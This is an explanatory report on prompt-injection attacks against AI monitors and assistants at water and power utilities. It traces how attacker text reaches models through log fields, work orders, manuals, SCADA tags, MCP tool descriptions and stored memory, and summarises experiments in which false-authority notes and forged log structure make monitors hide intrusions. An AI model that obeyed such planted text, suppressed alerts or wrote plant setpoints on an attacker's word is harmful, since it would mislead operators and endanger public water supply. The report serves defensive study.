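# Prompt injection against AI monitoring and assistant systems in critical infrastructure

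## What do AI systems do in a utility, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, an AI model that reads and produces text. The attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a manual or a line in a log, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The harm depends on what the model's owner lets it do. The attack can make a model that only writes summaries produce a misleading one, or make a model connected to other software operate that software.

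Water and power companies have begun to use language models to summarise alarms and answer operators' questions, and suppliers of control software now sell or test ways to connect the models to plant data. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a guest column published in Water Online on 30 September 2026, lists prompt injection, invented answers, sensitive data and autonomous agents among the warnings that the sector now hears about generative AI.

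### From the sensor to the office

A drinking-water utility takes water from a river, reservoir or well, treats it, and pumps it into storage tanks that supply the neighborhoods below. Computers run most of this. Engineers call those computers and their networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office IT that handles email and bills.

The chain starts with a sensor, such as a level gauge in a tank. The gauge sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a short program repeatedly. The program starts the pump when the tank falls to one level and stops it when the water reaches another. Those two levels are setpoints, the target values the controller works to. Designers also add interlocks, fixed rules in the controller or wiring that block an unsafe action no matter what command arrives. One common interlock keeps a pump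 from starting when its inlet has no water.

Operators rarely work with the PLC directly. They monitor and control the plant through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which collects readings from every site, displays them on screens and sends the operators' commands back to the sites. Each named value in the system, such as a tank level or a pump's on/off state, is called a tag. A database called the historian stores past readings. When a reading leaves its normal range, SCADA raises an alarm. Security software raises alerts about possible intruders, such as a login at an odd hour or an unknown laptop on the network. In a small utility, the same person may handle both alarms and alerts.

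Running a utility still depends heavily on experience. Andy Bochman's series for water utilities, which the consultancy West Yost publishes and which opens with *AI Guardrails #1*, describes a control room where the screens show only the current state and operators who see an odd reading call a senior technician, if one is available. Many utilities, he wrote, expect 30 to 40 per cent of their staff to retire within a few years. This largely explains why utilities buy AI assistants that can answer questions about the plant at any hour.

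Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue Model, which runs from the pump motor at level 0 to the office at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI in OT, with partner agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance uses the Purdue levels to show where AI fits.

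| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pump motors | None of its own; the devices supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, and remote terminal units at outlying sites | Small predictive models that detect anomalies on the spot or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
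| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

According to the agencies, numerical models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that the utility has exported from the OT network. Their table includes both established and possible uses, so it shows where AI tends to be used but not how many utilities use it there.

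### Numerical models, language models and agents

A numerical model takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. One type learns from months of readings how tank level, flow and pump current usually move together, and outputs a score that rises when they stop doing so. Others forecast demand or calculate the cheapest way to run a set of pumps.

Some AI systems already change settings on real plants. In *The Intelligent Ecosystem*, Stock describes two at his own company, the water and waste group Veolia, neither of which involves conversation with a person. One predicts the load arriving at a wastewater plant and sends instructions to the PLCs. The other calculates PLC setpoints for medium-sized plants, which serve the equivalent of up to 50,000 people.

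Veolia's language model has a more limited role. Talk to My Plant, which the company is developing with the French AI firm Mistral, lets operators and engineers ask questions in ordinary language and get answers or recommendations based on plant data. Stock counted twelve pilot sites, in France, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and elsewhere. All the pilot uses he described involve only reading data and giving advice, but the stated aim is for plants to perform autonomous actions under human supervision.

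Emerson, an American maker of control systems, has built language models into Ovation, its platform for power and water plants. Its Virtual Advisor reads live operating conditions, configuration and system history, and customers can add their own procedures and documents. *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* lists answers, warnings and step-by-step guidance among the product's functions, but lists no function for writing to equipment. In July 2026 Emerson announced five more products, which it calls agents, for launch that autumn (Emerson, 2026). One of them, the Alarm Insight Agent, ranks and summarises alarms when a disturbance sets off hundreds at once. It is an AI monitor, meaning a system in which a language model or similar AI reads alarms, alerts or logs and tells people which ones matter. Emerson promises that every recommendation goes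 through an operator and that the agents act only with human approval. The wording doesn't make clear whether, after approval, the operator makes the change at the SCADA screen or the software makes it.

Such products could be widely used. Emerson, which makes the Ovation control platform, claims in *Agents of Change* that the platform serves half of US generating capacity and half of US water treatment operations. But the AI functions require the recent 4.0 release, and Emerson has not published how many plants run them.

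Ovation is also an exception to the rule that language models run on office systems. Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* (2026), a data sheet, describes a product that explains why a start-up procedure has stalled, using language models that run on processors at the plant, inside the control system's closed network. This keeps plant data away from outside cloud services. It offers less protection against text that staff bring in, since the model reads whatever documents the site has loaded.

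An agent, in the strict sense, is a language model that can call tools. A tool call is a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. The model produces the request, and ordinary software carries it out. CISA and ASD's ACSC define agents more loosely, as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions, and makers use the term more loosely still. The main safety question about any product is whether its tools can only read, like one that fetches the tank level, or can write, like one that sets the pump's state.

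The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources, has made these connections much easier to build. Inductive Automation, which makes the widely used SCADA platform Ignition, announced an MCP module that would open tag data, databases and configuration to AI systems (Inductive Automation, 2025), and released a trial version in early 2026. According to the company's *MCP Module Early Access*, the trial comes with no support, no guarantee of stability and no ready-made tools. The customer writes a script and a description that helps the model choose it, and the module runs the script when the model calls it. The customer's script therefore determines whether the model can only read or can also write, and the notice contains no rule limiting scripts to reading.

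Early users have mostly done tamer things with it than that. In the maker's survey of people who downloaded the module, about 80 per cent wanted it for project development (scripts and screens), and nearly as many wanted it for data analysis and live troubleshooting. One engineer who posted a set of home-made tools warned others against using them in production. Inductive Automation now plans to release the full module in February 2027, with some tools of its own.

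Tatsoft's *AI-Native by architecture* covers a SCADA product, on sale since May 2026 and not specific to water, in which an AI client both reads and writes. It writes in the engineering tool, where it can create or alter tags, alarms and device definitions while an engineer watches. This differs from commanding a running pump, but a badly set alarm limit will take effect when the engineer puts the new configuration into service.

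There is less evidence from utilities themselves. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, published by the water technology company Xylem, reports that the Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which operates 14 wastewater plants, is piloting generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, and is working with other utilities on a shared system of agents. Xylem does not specify whether the AI in these pilots could change a dose or only suggest one. Nearly all of these accounts come from companies with something to sell, but they are reasonably consistent. Plants are now starting to use language models that read data and give advice, and customers can build ones that also write to plant systems. Some utilities have tried to keep generative AI out. Bochman doubts that a ban can last, because new versions of the SCADA and maintenance software that utilities already own include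 AI functions.

### An invented utility

Eastmere Water is an invented utility with one storage tank and one supply pump. It is simple enough to keep in mind while following an attack.

The tank is 6 metres deep. A PLC starts the pump when the level falls to 3 metres and stops it at 5. SCADA raises a low-level alarm at 2 metres and a high-level alarm at 5.5. A float switch near the rim is wired directly to the pump's power supply, and this interlock stops the pump before the tank can overflow. No device forces the pump to run when the tank is emptying.

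Eastmere has two AI systems, both on the office network at level 4. Its AI monitor receives a copy of every alert and alarm and writes a half-page summary for the operator coming on shift. It has no tools, so it can affect only the summary. Its AI assistant answers questions from staff. The assistant can search manuals, procedures and maintenance records, and it has two SCADA tools, one to read a tag and one to write a tag. The write tool lets it change the setpoints at 3 and 5 metres or stop the pump. This is more than Veolia or Emerson describe for their own products, but about what an Ignition customer could build with a few scripts.

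### One stream of text

Suppose an Eastmere operator asks the assistant why the pump stopped twice in the night. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the loop that such a system follows. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's question, and may also receive passages from a document store. It then generates a tool call. Other software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The first call might read the pump's tag, and the next might search the maintenance records.

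After a few turns, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the operator's question, two paragraphs of a pump manual, a maintenance note and some readings. These deserve very different degrees of trust, and only the developer and the operator have the authority to give orders. But the model receives all of it as one continuous piece of text.

A conventional program handles each kind of input separately. It reads the number in a level field only as a level, and nothing a sensor sends can become a command. Wang and colleagues' survey traces prompt injection to the lack of this separation in language models. Developers put markers between parts of the input, but the model processes everything as a single sequence, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. Language models use attention, a calculation of how much weight each part of the text should have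 in producing the next word. According to the survey, a well-made injection draws weight away from the developer's instructions and towards itself, so untrusted text steers how the system uses its authority.

Having the model ignore every instruction it finds in a document would defeat the purpose of many tasks. A start-up procedure, for example, is a list of instructions, and an operator who asks for help with a start-up wants the assistant to work from it. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. These tasks are common in utilities, but Wang and colleagues found that existing tests of defences largely leave them out.

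Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so the same input can produce different responses. An injection that fails once may succeed on a later attempt, so researchers report success as a rate over many attempts.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the instruction into the user's own message. At Eastmere, that would take a staff account or a malicious staff member. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in other material that the model reads. This requires no account on the AI system, only a way to get text into a log, document or record. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct. In 30 of the 37, the attacker wanted to compromise integrity, mostly by diverting the system from its task to another one. The attacker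 aimed to steal data in only four.

An attacker would use an indirect injection against Eastmere's AI monitor to change the shift summary, so that an alert about an intruder is reported as routine maintenance or left out. An attack on the assistant would target the tool that writes tags.

### What prompt injection is not

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is a victim, and the attacker may want an entirely ordinary action, such as stopping a pump, which Eastmere's assistant does on request. Wang and colleagues excluded jailbreaking from their collection of attack papers. Bochman warns utilities that the most advanced models remained highly susceptible to jailbreaking as of early 2026. That is a reason for caution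 about the models' training in general, but it does not measure how often text in a maintenance record will cause an assistant to change a setpoint.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns, and the damage stays in the model wherever it runs. Prompt injection doesn't change the model, so its effect ends when the planted text is removed from everything the system reads or remembers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use "supply-chain prompt injection" for both poisoned training sets and poisoned document stores. It is more useful for a utility to distinguish them, because it can search its own document store for a planted passage but has no practical way to search the training data of a model it bought.

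An attacker can mislead an AI monitor without using any text by falsifying sensor readings. If an attacker makes Eastmere's level gauge report 4 metres when the tank holds 2, the PLC leaves the pump off, SCADA raises no alarm, and the operator sees a normal level. The AI monitor will describe the night as quiet, which is correct given the data it received. Defending the language model would not help in this case, but a second gauge might.

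A purely numerical detector takes only numbers as input, so an attacker cannot use text to instruct it to ignore an intruder. An attacker who controls the numbers can still feed it values within the range it has learned to treat as normal. CISA and ASD's ACSC list such adversarial inputs, along with data poisoning, among the threats that operators should plan for. In some systems, a numerical detector flags an anomaly and a language model then writes the explanation that the operator reads. Injected text can change the explanation in such a system, though not the detector's score.

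## How can an attacker's text reach an AI system inside a utility?

Many people could attempt an indirect injection at Eastmere without logging in to any of its computers, by getting text they wrote into a model's input.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of how an attacker's text reaches a model. The attacker can plant the text on a web page or in a document that a search later retrieves, or send it directly, for example to a mailbox that a model sorts. A user can also paste it in by accident after copying a passage from the attacker's site. The planted text may be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

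Utilities have all of these openings, plus a few that come with control software. The table describes a utility that hasn't yet limited what its AI systems read.

| Where the text sits | Who can write there | Access they need first | Which AI system reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log fields (web addresses, browser names, attempted usernames) | Anyone who can reach a public server | None | AI monitor | Until the log expires, though the monitor may read it only once |
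| Customer reports | Anyone with the web form | None, or a customer account | AI assistant, or a tool that sorts reports | As long as the utility keeps the report |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has a staff address | None | AI assistant with a mailbox | Until someone deletes the message |
| Web pages | The page's owner, or anyone who can post on it | None at the utility | AI assistant with web search | Until the page changes |
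| Work orders and maintenance notes | Staff and contractors, and outsiders whose words staff copy | An account, or a report that someone copies | AI assistant | Often years |
| Vendor manuals in a search index | The supplier, or someone who alters the file on the way | Control of the supplier's files or of a download site | AI assistant | Until someone removes the file from the index |
| Tag descriptions and alarm messages | Control engineers and outside integrators | Engineering access to SCADA | AI monitor and AI assistant | Until an engineer rewrites them |
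| MCP tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool server | An installed server, or control of its updates | AI assistant | Every session that loads the tool |
| Stored memory | The assistant, acting on text it has read | Any route that reaches an assistant with memory | AI assistant | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |

### Log fields

An attacker can get text into a utility's logs without breaking in, because the utility's own software puts it there. Suppose a stranger sends a request to Eastmere's public billing site. The request includes a web address and a browser name, and the sender can set both to almost any text. A login attempt also includes a username. If the request looks hostile, security software copies these fields word for word into a log so that investigators can see exactly what the sender typed. Eastmere's AI monitor then reads the log.

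*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send traffic to public services but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log after the defender has stored it. Such an attacker can still choose the text of a browser name, a web address, the body of a request, a domain-name lookup or an attempted username. The same request can contain both the intrusion attempt and an instruction for the monitor to overlook it. In the paper's tests, the share of injections that worked ranged from zero to 96 per cent, depending on the wording, the task and the defence.

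Some fields are much less useful to an attacker. An outsider may be able to choose the network address a connection comes from, but can't write a sentence in that field. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026), which describes an AI agent that investigates intruders who touch a decoy, makes the same distinction between fields the client supplies and fields the cloud provider fills in.

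An attacker can find fields that accept outside text by causing errors. Software usually records failed requests along with the input that caused them, to help engineers trace the fault. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that any ordinary user whose input triggers an error in a cloud application can put text in its log. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, automated the search. Their tool explores a public website, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change, including the addresses of pages that don't exist. Against a test social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. The researchers could count these records because they had access to the test system. A real attacker could not count them, but wouldn't need to know which requests had worked.

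This method is noisy, which is normally a drawback for an attacker but can help here. Some AI agents start work only when an alert fires, and a burst of failed requests can set off the alert that makes the agent read the log.

Google's commercial assistant for cloud customers has had this weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the security company put instructions into a log through the browser-name field. The assistant acted on them when a user asked an ordinary question about recent activity. The full log entry was visible only if the user clicked through to further details. Google's fix, in place by March 2025, was to stop displaying clickable links in log summaries. This prevented one harmful result, a phishing link, but outsiders could still write text into the logs.

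All of this work concerns web and cloud systems. A water utility has similar internet-facing systems, such as a billing site, a customer portal or a login page for remote staff, and an AI monitor that reads their alerts is exposed in the same way. A monitor that reads only plant alarms is not, unless outsiders can reach part of the plant network.

### Reports, emails and web pages

Customers write to water companies about brown water, low pressure and burst mains, so a model that sorts these reports routinely reads free text from strangers. Pasquini and colleagues consider support tickets, the IT equivalent, close to ideal for an attacker, who chooses both the text and when the agent reads it.

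Emails and web pages work in much the same way, except that the reader may not see all the text the model receives. When Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser, instructions on a page affected the model even when they were hidden from the user. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment in a page's source code, which the browser doesn't display but the model may receive. An employee who looks over a page before asking for a summary may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

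Eastmere's assistant has no mailbox and no web search, so attackers can't yet use either route. A customer's text could still reach it through a clerk. For example, a customer might describe a leak, and the clerk might paste the description into a work order. The assistant could later find that work order while searching the maintenance records, where the customer's text is mixed with notes written by staff.

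Some defences treat internal records as trusted. Chang and colleagues classify each source by the label the system's policy gives it, and stress that a trusted label doesn't make the contents harmless. An attacker who gets text into a trusted source can avoid restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones. A malicious employee can put text there directly, without needing a clerk to enter it.

### Manuals and work orders

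Planting a passage in a manual takes more effort than planting one in a log, but the passage can stay there for years. Staff download the manual, software divides it into passages, and the assistant retrieves those that match a question. The assistant is likely to retrieve planted text about restarting a pump when an operator asks how to restart one, which is also when the operator is most likely to act on it. Greshake and colleagues noted that even an offline model can be attacked this way if someone has poisoned its document store.

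*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested prompt injections against five models doing six industrial paperwork jobs, including extracting data from datasheets, checking suppliers' offers, and turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. The attacks succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when the planted text was inside a source document, and 73.2 per cent when it was at the end of the prompt, where an outsider usually can't add text.

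On the work-order task, text that replaced true information with false information succeeded in 97 per cent of trials, while text that told the model to leave information out succeeded in 27 per cent. Watson and colleagues suggest that false corrections succeed because they look routine. Maintenance records are full of real corrections, such as a note that a newer part has a different pressure limit, and an assistant that ignored them would often be wrong.

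The averages don't show how often attacks would succeed against a current product, because three of the five models were small open ones. Attacks on each of those succeeded more than 83 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent for the Claude Sonnet model, though it still accepted 45 per cent of the falsifications. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers scored success by searching the output for known markers, so the figures also don't show whether a technician would have spotted the false entry.

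### Tag descriptions and alarm messages

A tag in a SCADA system usually has text attached to its value. An engineer types a description, a unit and perhaps the message shown when an alarm goes off. An AI assistant needs this text because a reading of 4.2 means little without a label identifying it as the level of Eastmere's tank in metres.

*PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, includes sample instructions for a factory agent that reads SCADA and time-series data. The instructions limit the agent to reading, which would restrict what a hijacked agent could do but not what text it takes in.

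This route looks less attractive than the others, because someone who can edit tag descriptions can often edit alarm limits too, and can do more damage by changing those than by planting text for a model to read. It is more useful to someone with partial access, such as a contractor who prepares tag lists for an engineer to import, or an operator who can comment on an alarm but can't change setpoints. Some field devices also report their own names or fault messages as text, so an intruder at an unattended pumping station might be able to change what a device sends. AI tools that create tags and alarms, like Tatsoft's, could copy planted text into a description without anyone typing it there.

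These cases follow from how SCADA software works. The experiments by Shah, by Pandey and Bhujang, and by Pasquini and colleagues used web or cloud records, so they did not test how a model would treat the same text in a SCADA tag.

### Tool descriptions and skill files

When an AI assistant connects to an MCP server, the server sends it descriptions of the available tools, which the model uses to choose one. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the maintainer of a malicious server can exploit these descriptions. The model receives the full description but the user sees a shortened version, so an attacker can open with a harmless sentence and put malicious instructions below it.

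In what Song and colleagues call a puppet attack, a malicious tool's description changes how the model uses a trusted tool from another server, so the malicious tool needs no power of its own. If Eastmere installed a weather tool to help forecast demand, its description could influence how the assistant used the tool that writes tags.

Checking the description once isn't enough, because the server's maintainer can behave well at first and change the text later, which Song and colleagues call a rug pull. Two common ways of launching an MCP server download a fresh copy each time, so a utility may run a different version from the one its engineer inspected.

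Song and colleagues also tested whether directories and users would catch such servers. Three public directories accepted their test server, but this is limited evidence of poor checking because the server contained no harmful function and they stated this in its documentation. Their user study provides stronger evidence that malicious servers can go unnoticed, as 20 participants had trouble identifying four malicious servers mixed with eight ordinary ones. Attacks on five leading models succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average.

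A successful attack may not visibly affect the user's work. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used tool descriptions to make agents finish a legitimate job and then make an extra call that sent the attacker a copy of the user's question and the answer. Success rates ranged from 62.64 to 100 per cent across 18 pairings of model and server, and in 16 of them the share of legitimate tasks completed changed by no more than 6.63 percentage points. At a water company, the stolen text could include tag names, tank levels and the faults that worry operators, all of which would help someone plan a second attack.

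Skill files raise a similar problem. A skill is a folder of instructions, often from a third party, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) recorded attack success rates of up to 80 per cent with leading models. Many defences look for instructions hidden among data, which is of little use here because a skill file consists entirely of instructions, and the defence would have to work out which ones are malicious.

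Customers of Inductive Automation's trial module must write their own tools, and Eastmere wrote both of its SCADA tools. To use this route, an attacker would need to alter those scripts or get someone at Eastmere to install a third-party server or skill. The utility's main protection against this is its control over who may install what.

### Stored memory

Some AI assistants save notes from one session to use in the next. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into such a memory and return later, or spread if several applications shared the same memory.

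Chang and colleagues explain why memory poisoning defeats some defences, using an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as their example. A document from an untrusted source leads the assistant to save a rule to its memory. In a later session, the assistant loads the rule, and the system may treat it as trusted guidance. A defence that restricts what untrusted documents can cause does not block the rule, because the rule now comes from memory. The rule can also include a condition, so that it takes effect only when a user makes a particular request.

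Suppose Eastmere turned on memory for its assistant. An attacker plants a maintenance note that causes the assistant to remember that low-level alarms at the tank come from a faulty gauge. An engineer finds the note a week later and deletes it. The next month an operator asks about a low-level alarm, and the assistant blames the gauge. The engineer would have had to search the assistant's memory too.

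### What the attacker has to know

The attacker has to know, or guess, that a model reads a particular field and roughly what job it does there, but doesn't need the exact prompt. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who knows only that a language model processes the logs. Pasquini and colleagues assume even less knowledge of the particular target. Their attacker doesn't know which model the defender uses, which inputs it records, or whether a person approves the agent's actions.

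Some knowledge of the agent's purpose does help an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues found that standard injection wording mostly failed against agents that diagnose faults. Text that gave a plausible cause for the fault and a matching repair worked better. It used details such as the web server's version, which anyone can learn by scanning a public site. Shah saw the same pattern with GPT-4o, which resisted a crude override in all five trials but carried out a command disguised as a standard procedure in all five.

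Someone attacking Eastmere would therefore benefit from knowing how water operators write. They could learn much of that from public manuals, and might find out from a supplier's press release which AI product the utility uses. They might not need the pump's tag name if the assistant can look it up.

An outsider usually lacks feedback. Someone who plants text in a log never sees the shift summary, so they can't easily tell whether the monitor followed the instruction. Repeated attempts make success more likely, but each one leaves another record for an investigator to find.

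### What network separation stops

Utilities often keep plant equipment on a separate network, and some use a one-way link, a device whose hardware lets data leave the plant but not enter it. An AI system on the office side may still be able to do harm despite these protections.

The conclusion is largely right for direct commands. If Eastmere put a one-way link between its plant and its office, the assistant's write tool would stop working because its requests could not reach SCADA. The assistant would have to read a copy of the plant's data in the office. An injection could still mislead the assistant, but could no longer make it stop the pump.

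The link does not stop an attacker's text from reaching the model. Alarm messages and operators' comments still travel out of the plant with the readings, while browser names from the billing site start on the office side and never cross the link. The AI monitor reads and summarizes all of this, and an operator takes the summary into the control room. If the summary describes an intruder as routine maintenance, the operator may ignore a real alert. If an assistant recommends a different setpoint, the operator may type it in. The advice gets back into the plant through the operator, whose judgment is the remaining protection, along with any interlocks the plant has.

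Putting the model inside the plant network, as Emerson does with its start-up assistant, can close some of these routes. With no connection to the outside, the model can't read a malicious web page or fetch the second part of a two-part injection. A tool server can't download a new description, and an attack like the one by Hu and colleagues can't send its copy out. An attacker's text can still arrive in documents that staff and contractors bring in.

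A utility can also limit the kinds of data that cross the boundary. A channel that carries only numbers, such as tank level, flow and a code for the pump's state, can't carry an instruction in words. Software in the office can turn the code for a low level into a fixed phrase from its own list, which no one at the plant end can change. A string field accepts free text, so including one gives an attacker's text a way through again, even if the link runs only one way. But removing every string field also removes useful information, such as an operator's comment that a gauge sticks in cold weather, which may explain an alarm better than any reading does.

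## Can injected text make an AI monitor miss an attack?

An attacker who gets text into a log succeeds only if the AI monitor then labels an intrusion harmless or leaves it out of the summary. Experiments on security logs show that this can happen, but the rate varies greatly with the model, the wording of the injected text and the monitor's task. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a plant's alarms.

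### GPT-4o mini as a security analyst

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed test of suppression. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, as the analyst. Each test condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 80 of ordinary traffic and 120 of attacks such as password guessing, scanning, and attempts to smuggle database commands into a web form. A program injected text into one field of every attack entry, chosen at random from the fields an outsider can write to. The model processed the entries one at a time, with its randomness setting at zero.

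There were four types of injected text. A direct override is an instruction to ignore the model's other instructions and call the log entry harmless. A false claim of authority is a fake note saying that the security team has already approved the entry. Imitated log structure uses fake markers to make the entry appear to have ended, then adds a forged verdict. Obfuscated text is an override made to look like encoded data.

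The model labelled log entries, summarised them and recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang counted an injection against labelling as successful when the model labelled a malicious entry benign, so the success rate for labelling is the suppression rate. An injection against a recommendation succeeded when the model advised doing nothing. An injection against a summary succeeded when the summary followed the injected text, omitted the attack, or ended in a benign judgment that the log contradicted.

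The experiment tested four classes of text on three jobs under four defence settings, for a total of 48 conditions. With no defence, the model received a bare description of its role and the log fields run together as text. The "marked fields" setting put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The "keyword filter" setting added software that blanked out phrases typical of injections. The "constrained output" setting kept the marked fields, dropped the filter, and limited the model's answer to a fixed list of labels or prewritten sentences.

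The table gives the percentage of the 120 malicious entries on which each attack succeeded. It leaves out obfuscated text, which failed every time.

| Job | Injected text | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
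| Summary | Direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation | Direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Direct overrides, the best-known kind of prompt injection, did not suppress any malicious entries in the labelling task. False claims of authority suppressed 68 per cent of them (82 of 120) when there was no defence. Marking the fields cut this to 15 per cent, and a keyword filter cut it to 22 per cent. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points for the main results, so the difference between the two defences may not be real.

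The 33 per cent suppression rate under constrained output is harder to dismiss. This setting differs from marked fields only in limiting the model's answers, yet suppression doubled. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that forcing the model to choose between two answers makes it label more entries benign. But their description of the setting lists three permitted labels, including "suspicious", so this explanation is doubtful. In any case, a fixed list of answers keeps the attacker's words off the operator's screen, but those words can still influence which answer the model picks.

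Averaged over all jobs and classes of injected text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 17.3 with marked fields, 13.2 with the keyword filter and 11.8 with constrained output. These averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include a class of text that never worked and that an attacker would not keep using. The best wording still succeeded against constrained output on 33 per cent of labels, 38 per cent of summaries and 20 per cent of recommendations. The keyword filter did about as well against the best wording, with attack success rates of 22, 35 and 21 per cent.

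*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, a 2026 paper on AI tools for security centres, describes a filter that raised detection of injected text from 25.0 to 94.5 per cent on the paper's own test set. That figure does not measure how many attacks a monitor would miss.

Pandey and Bhujang did not report a run without injected text, so their results don't directly show how many attacks the model misses on its own. It probably misses few, because it labelled none of the 120 attacks benign when the entry contained a direct override or obfuscated text. The false claims of authority therefore probably account for most of the 68 per cent. This isn't certain, because a crude override can also make an entry look more suspicious.

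### Why summaries fare worse than labels

When there was no defence, injected text that imitated log structure suppressed 17 per cent of labels but distorted 96 per cent of summaries. The average across all four attack classes was 21 per cent for labels and 38 per cent for summaries. False authority was an exception, succeeding more often against labels than summaries when there was no defence.

Labeling a log entry takes a single decision, and smuggled database commands in the entry are strong evidence for one label. Summarizing a log takes many decisions about what to mention, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Suppose a log shows that someone tried twelve passwords on Eastmere's remote login page and then got in. A summary could accurately report one successful remote login overnight but omit the failures, leaving the operator no reason to look further.

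Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An injection succeeded against a label only if it changed the label all the way to "benign", while it could succeed against a summary just by making the summary omit the attack. The wider definition suits the harm a bad summary does, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Pandey and Bhujang also don't explain how they judged the summaries, and the method can affect the result. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, warn that software that extracts verdicts from a model's free text can distort the measured accuracy of security-log classifiers.

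A utility that searched its attack summaries for the word "benign" would miss most of those distorted by injected text. In the undefended test with imitated structure, 96 per cent of summaries were distorted, but Pandey and Bhujang recorded an explicit benign label in none. Across all their summary conditions, explicit labels account for only about 7 per cent of the distortions. The exact share is uncertain, because the one distorted summary they print does call the traffic benign and the scoring may have recognised only certain forms of the label. A word search would still miss summaries that leave out details of the attack without calling the traffic benign.

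Evidence from newer models suggests another reason summaries are vulnerable. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, compared injections that make a model abandon the user's task with injections that leave most of the answer correct but change one part. With the second kind, an assistant announcing a workshop might give the right room but the wrong starting time. The researchers tested seven models on documents from ten datasets, with three attempts per document, and excluded errors that a model also made without an injection.

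GPT-5.6 Sol followed injections of the first kind, such as inserting an advertisement, on 0.4 per cent of documents, but accepted small false changes on 33.0 per cent. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 2.4 and 19.2 per cent, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.3 and 9.6 per cent. The system message had marked the documents as untrusted. Describing one intruder as a contractor in a shift summary is a small false change, since the result still looks like the summary the operator asked for.

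These results don't show that summarising is always the riskier task. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted false changes on 46.5 per cent of documents in one summarising dataset and 19.0 per cent in another, a set of news articles. Gong and colleagues used general documents, so the rates for logs could be higher or lower.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Pandey and Bhujang's 48 conditions on a 2026 model. In the closest test, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's computers using Google's published descriptions of its own. Ordinary detection software combines suspicious events into alerts. A Gemini model then receives each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as who is on call. If the model answers "benign" with enough confidence, the system closes the alert and no analyst sees it.

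Fixed injected text rarely made a model close an attack. Canale put override orders and similar strings into every field the attacker could write. The strings caused the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one attack, but also to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. They did not cause the larger Gemini 4 to close any.

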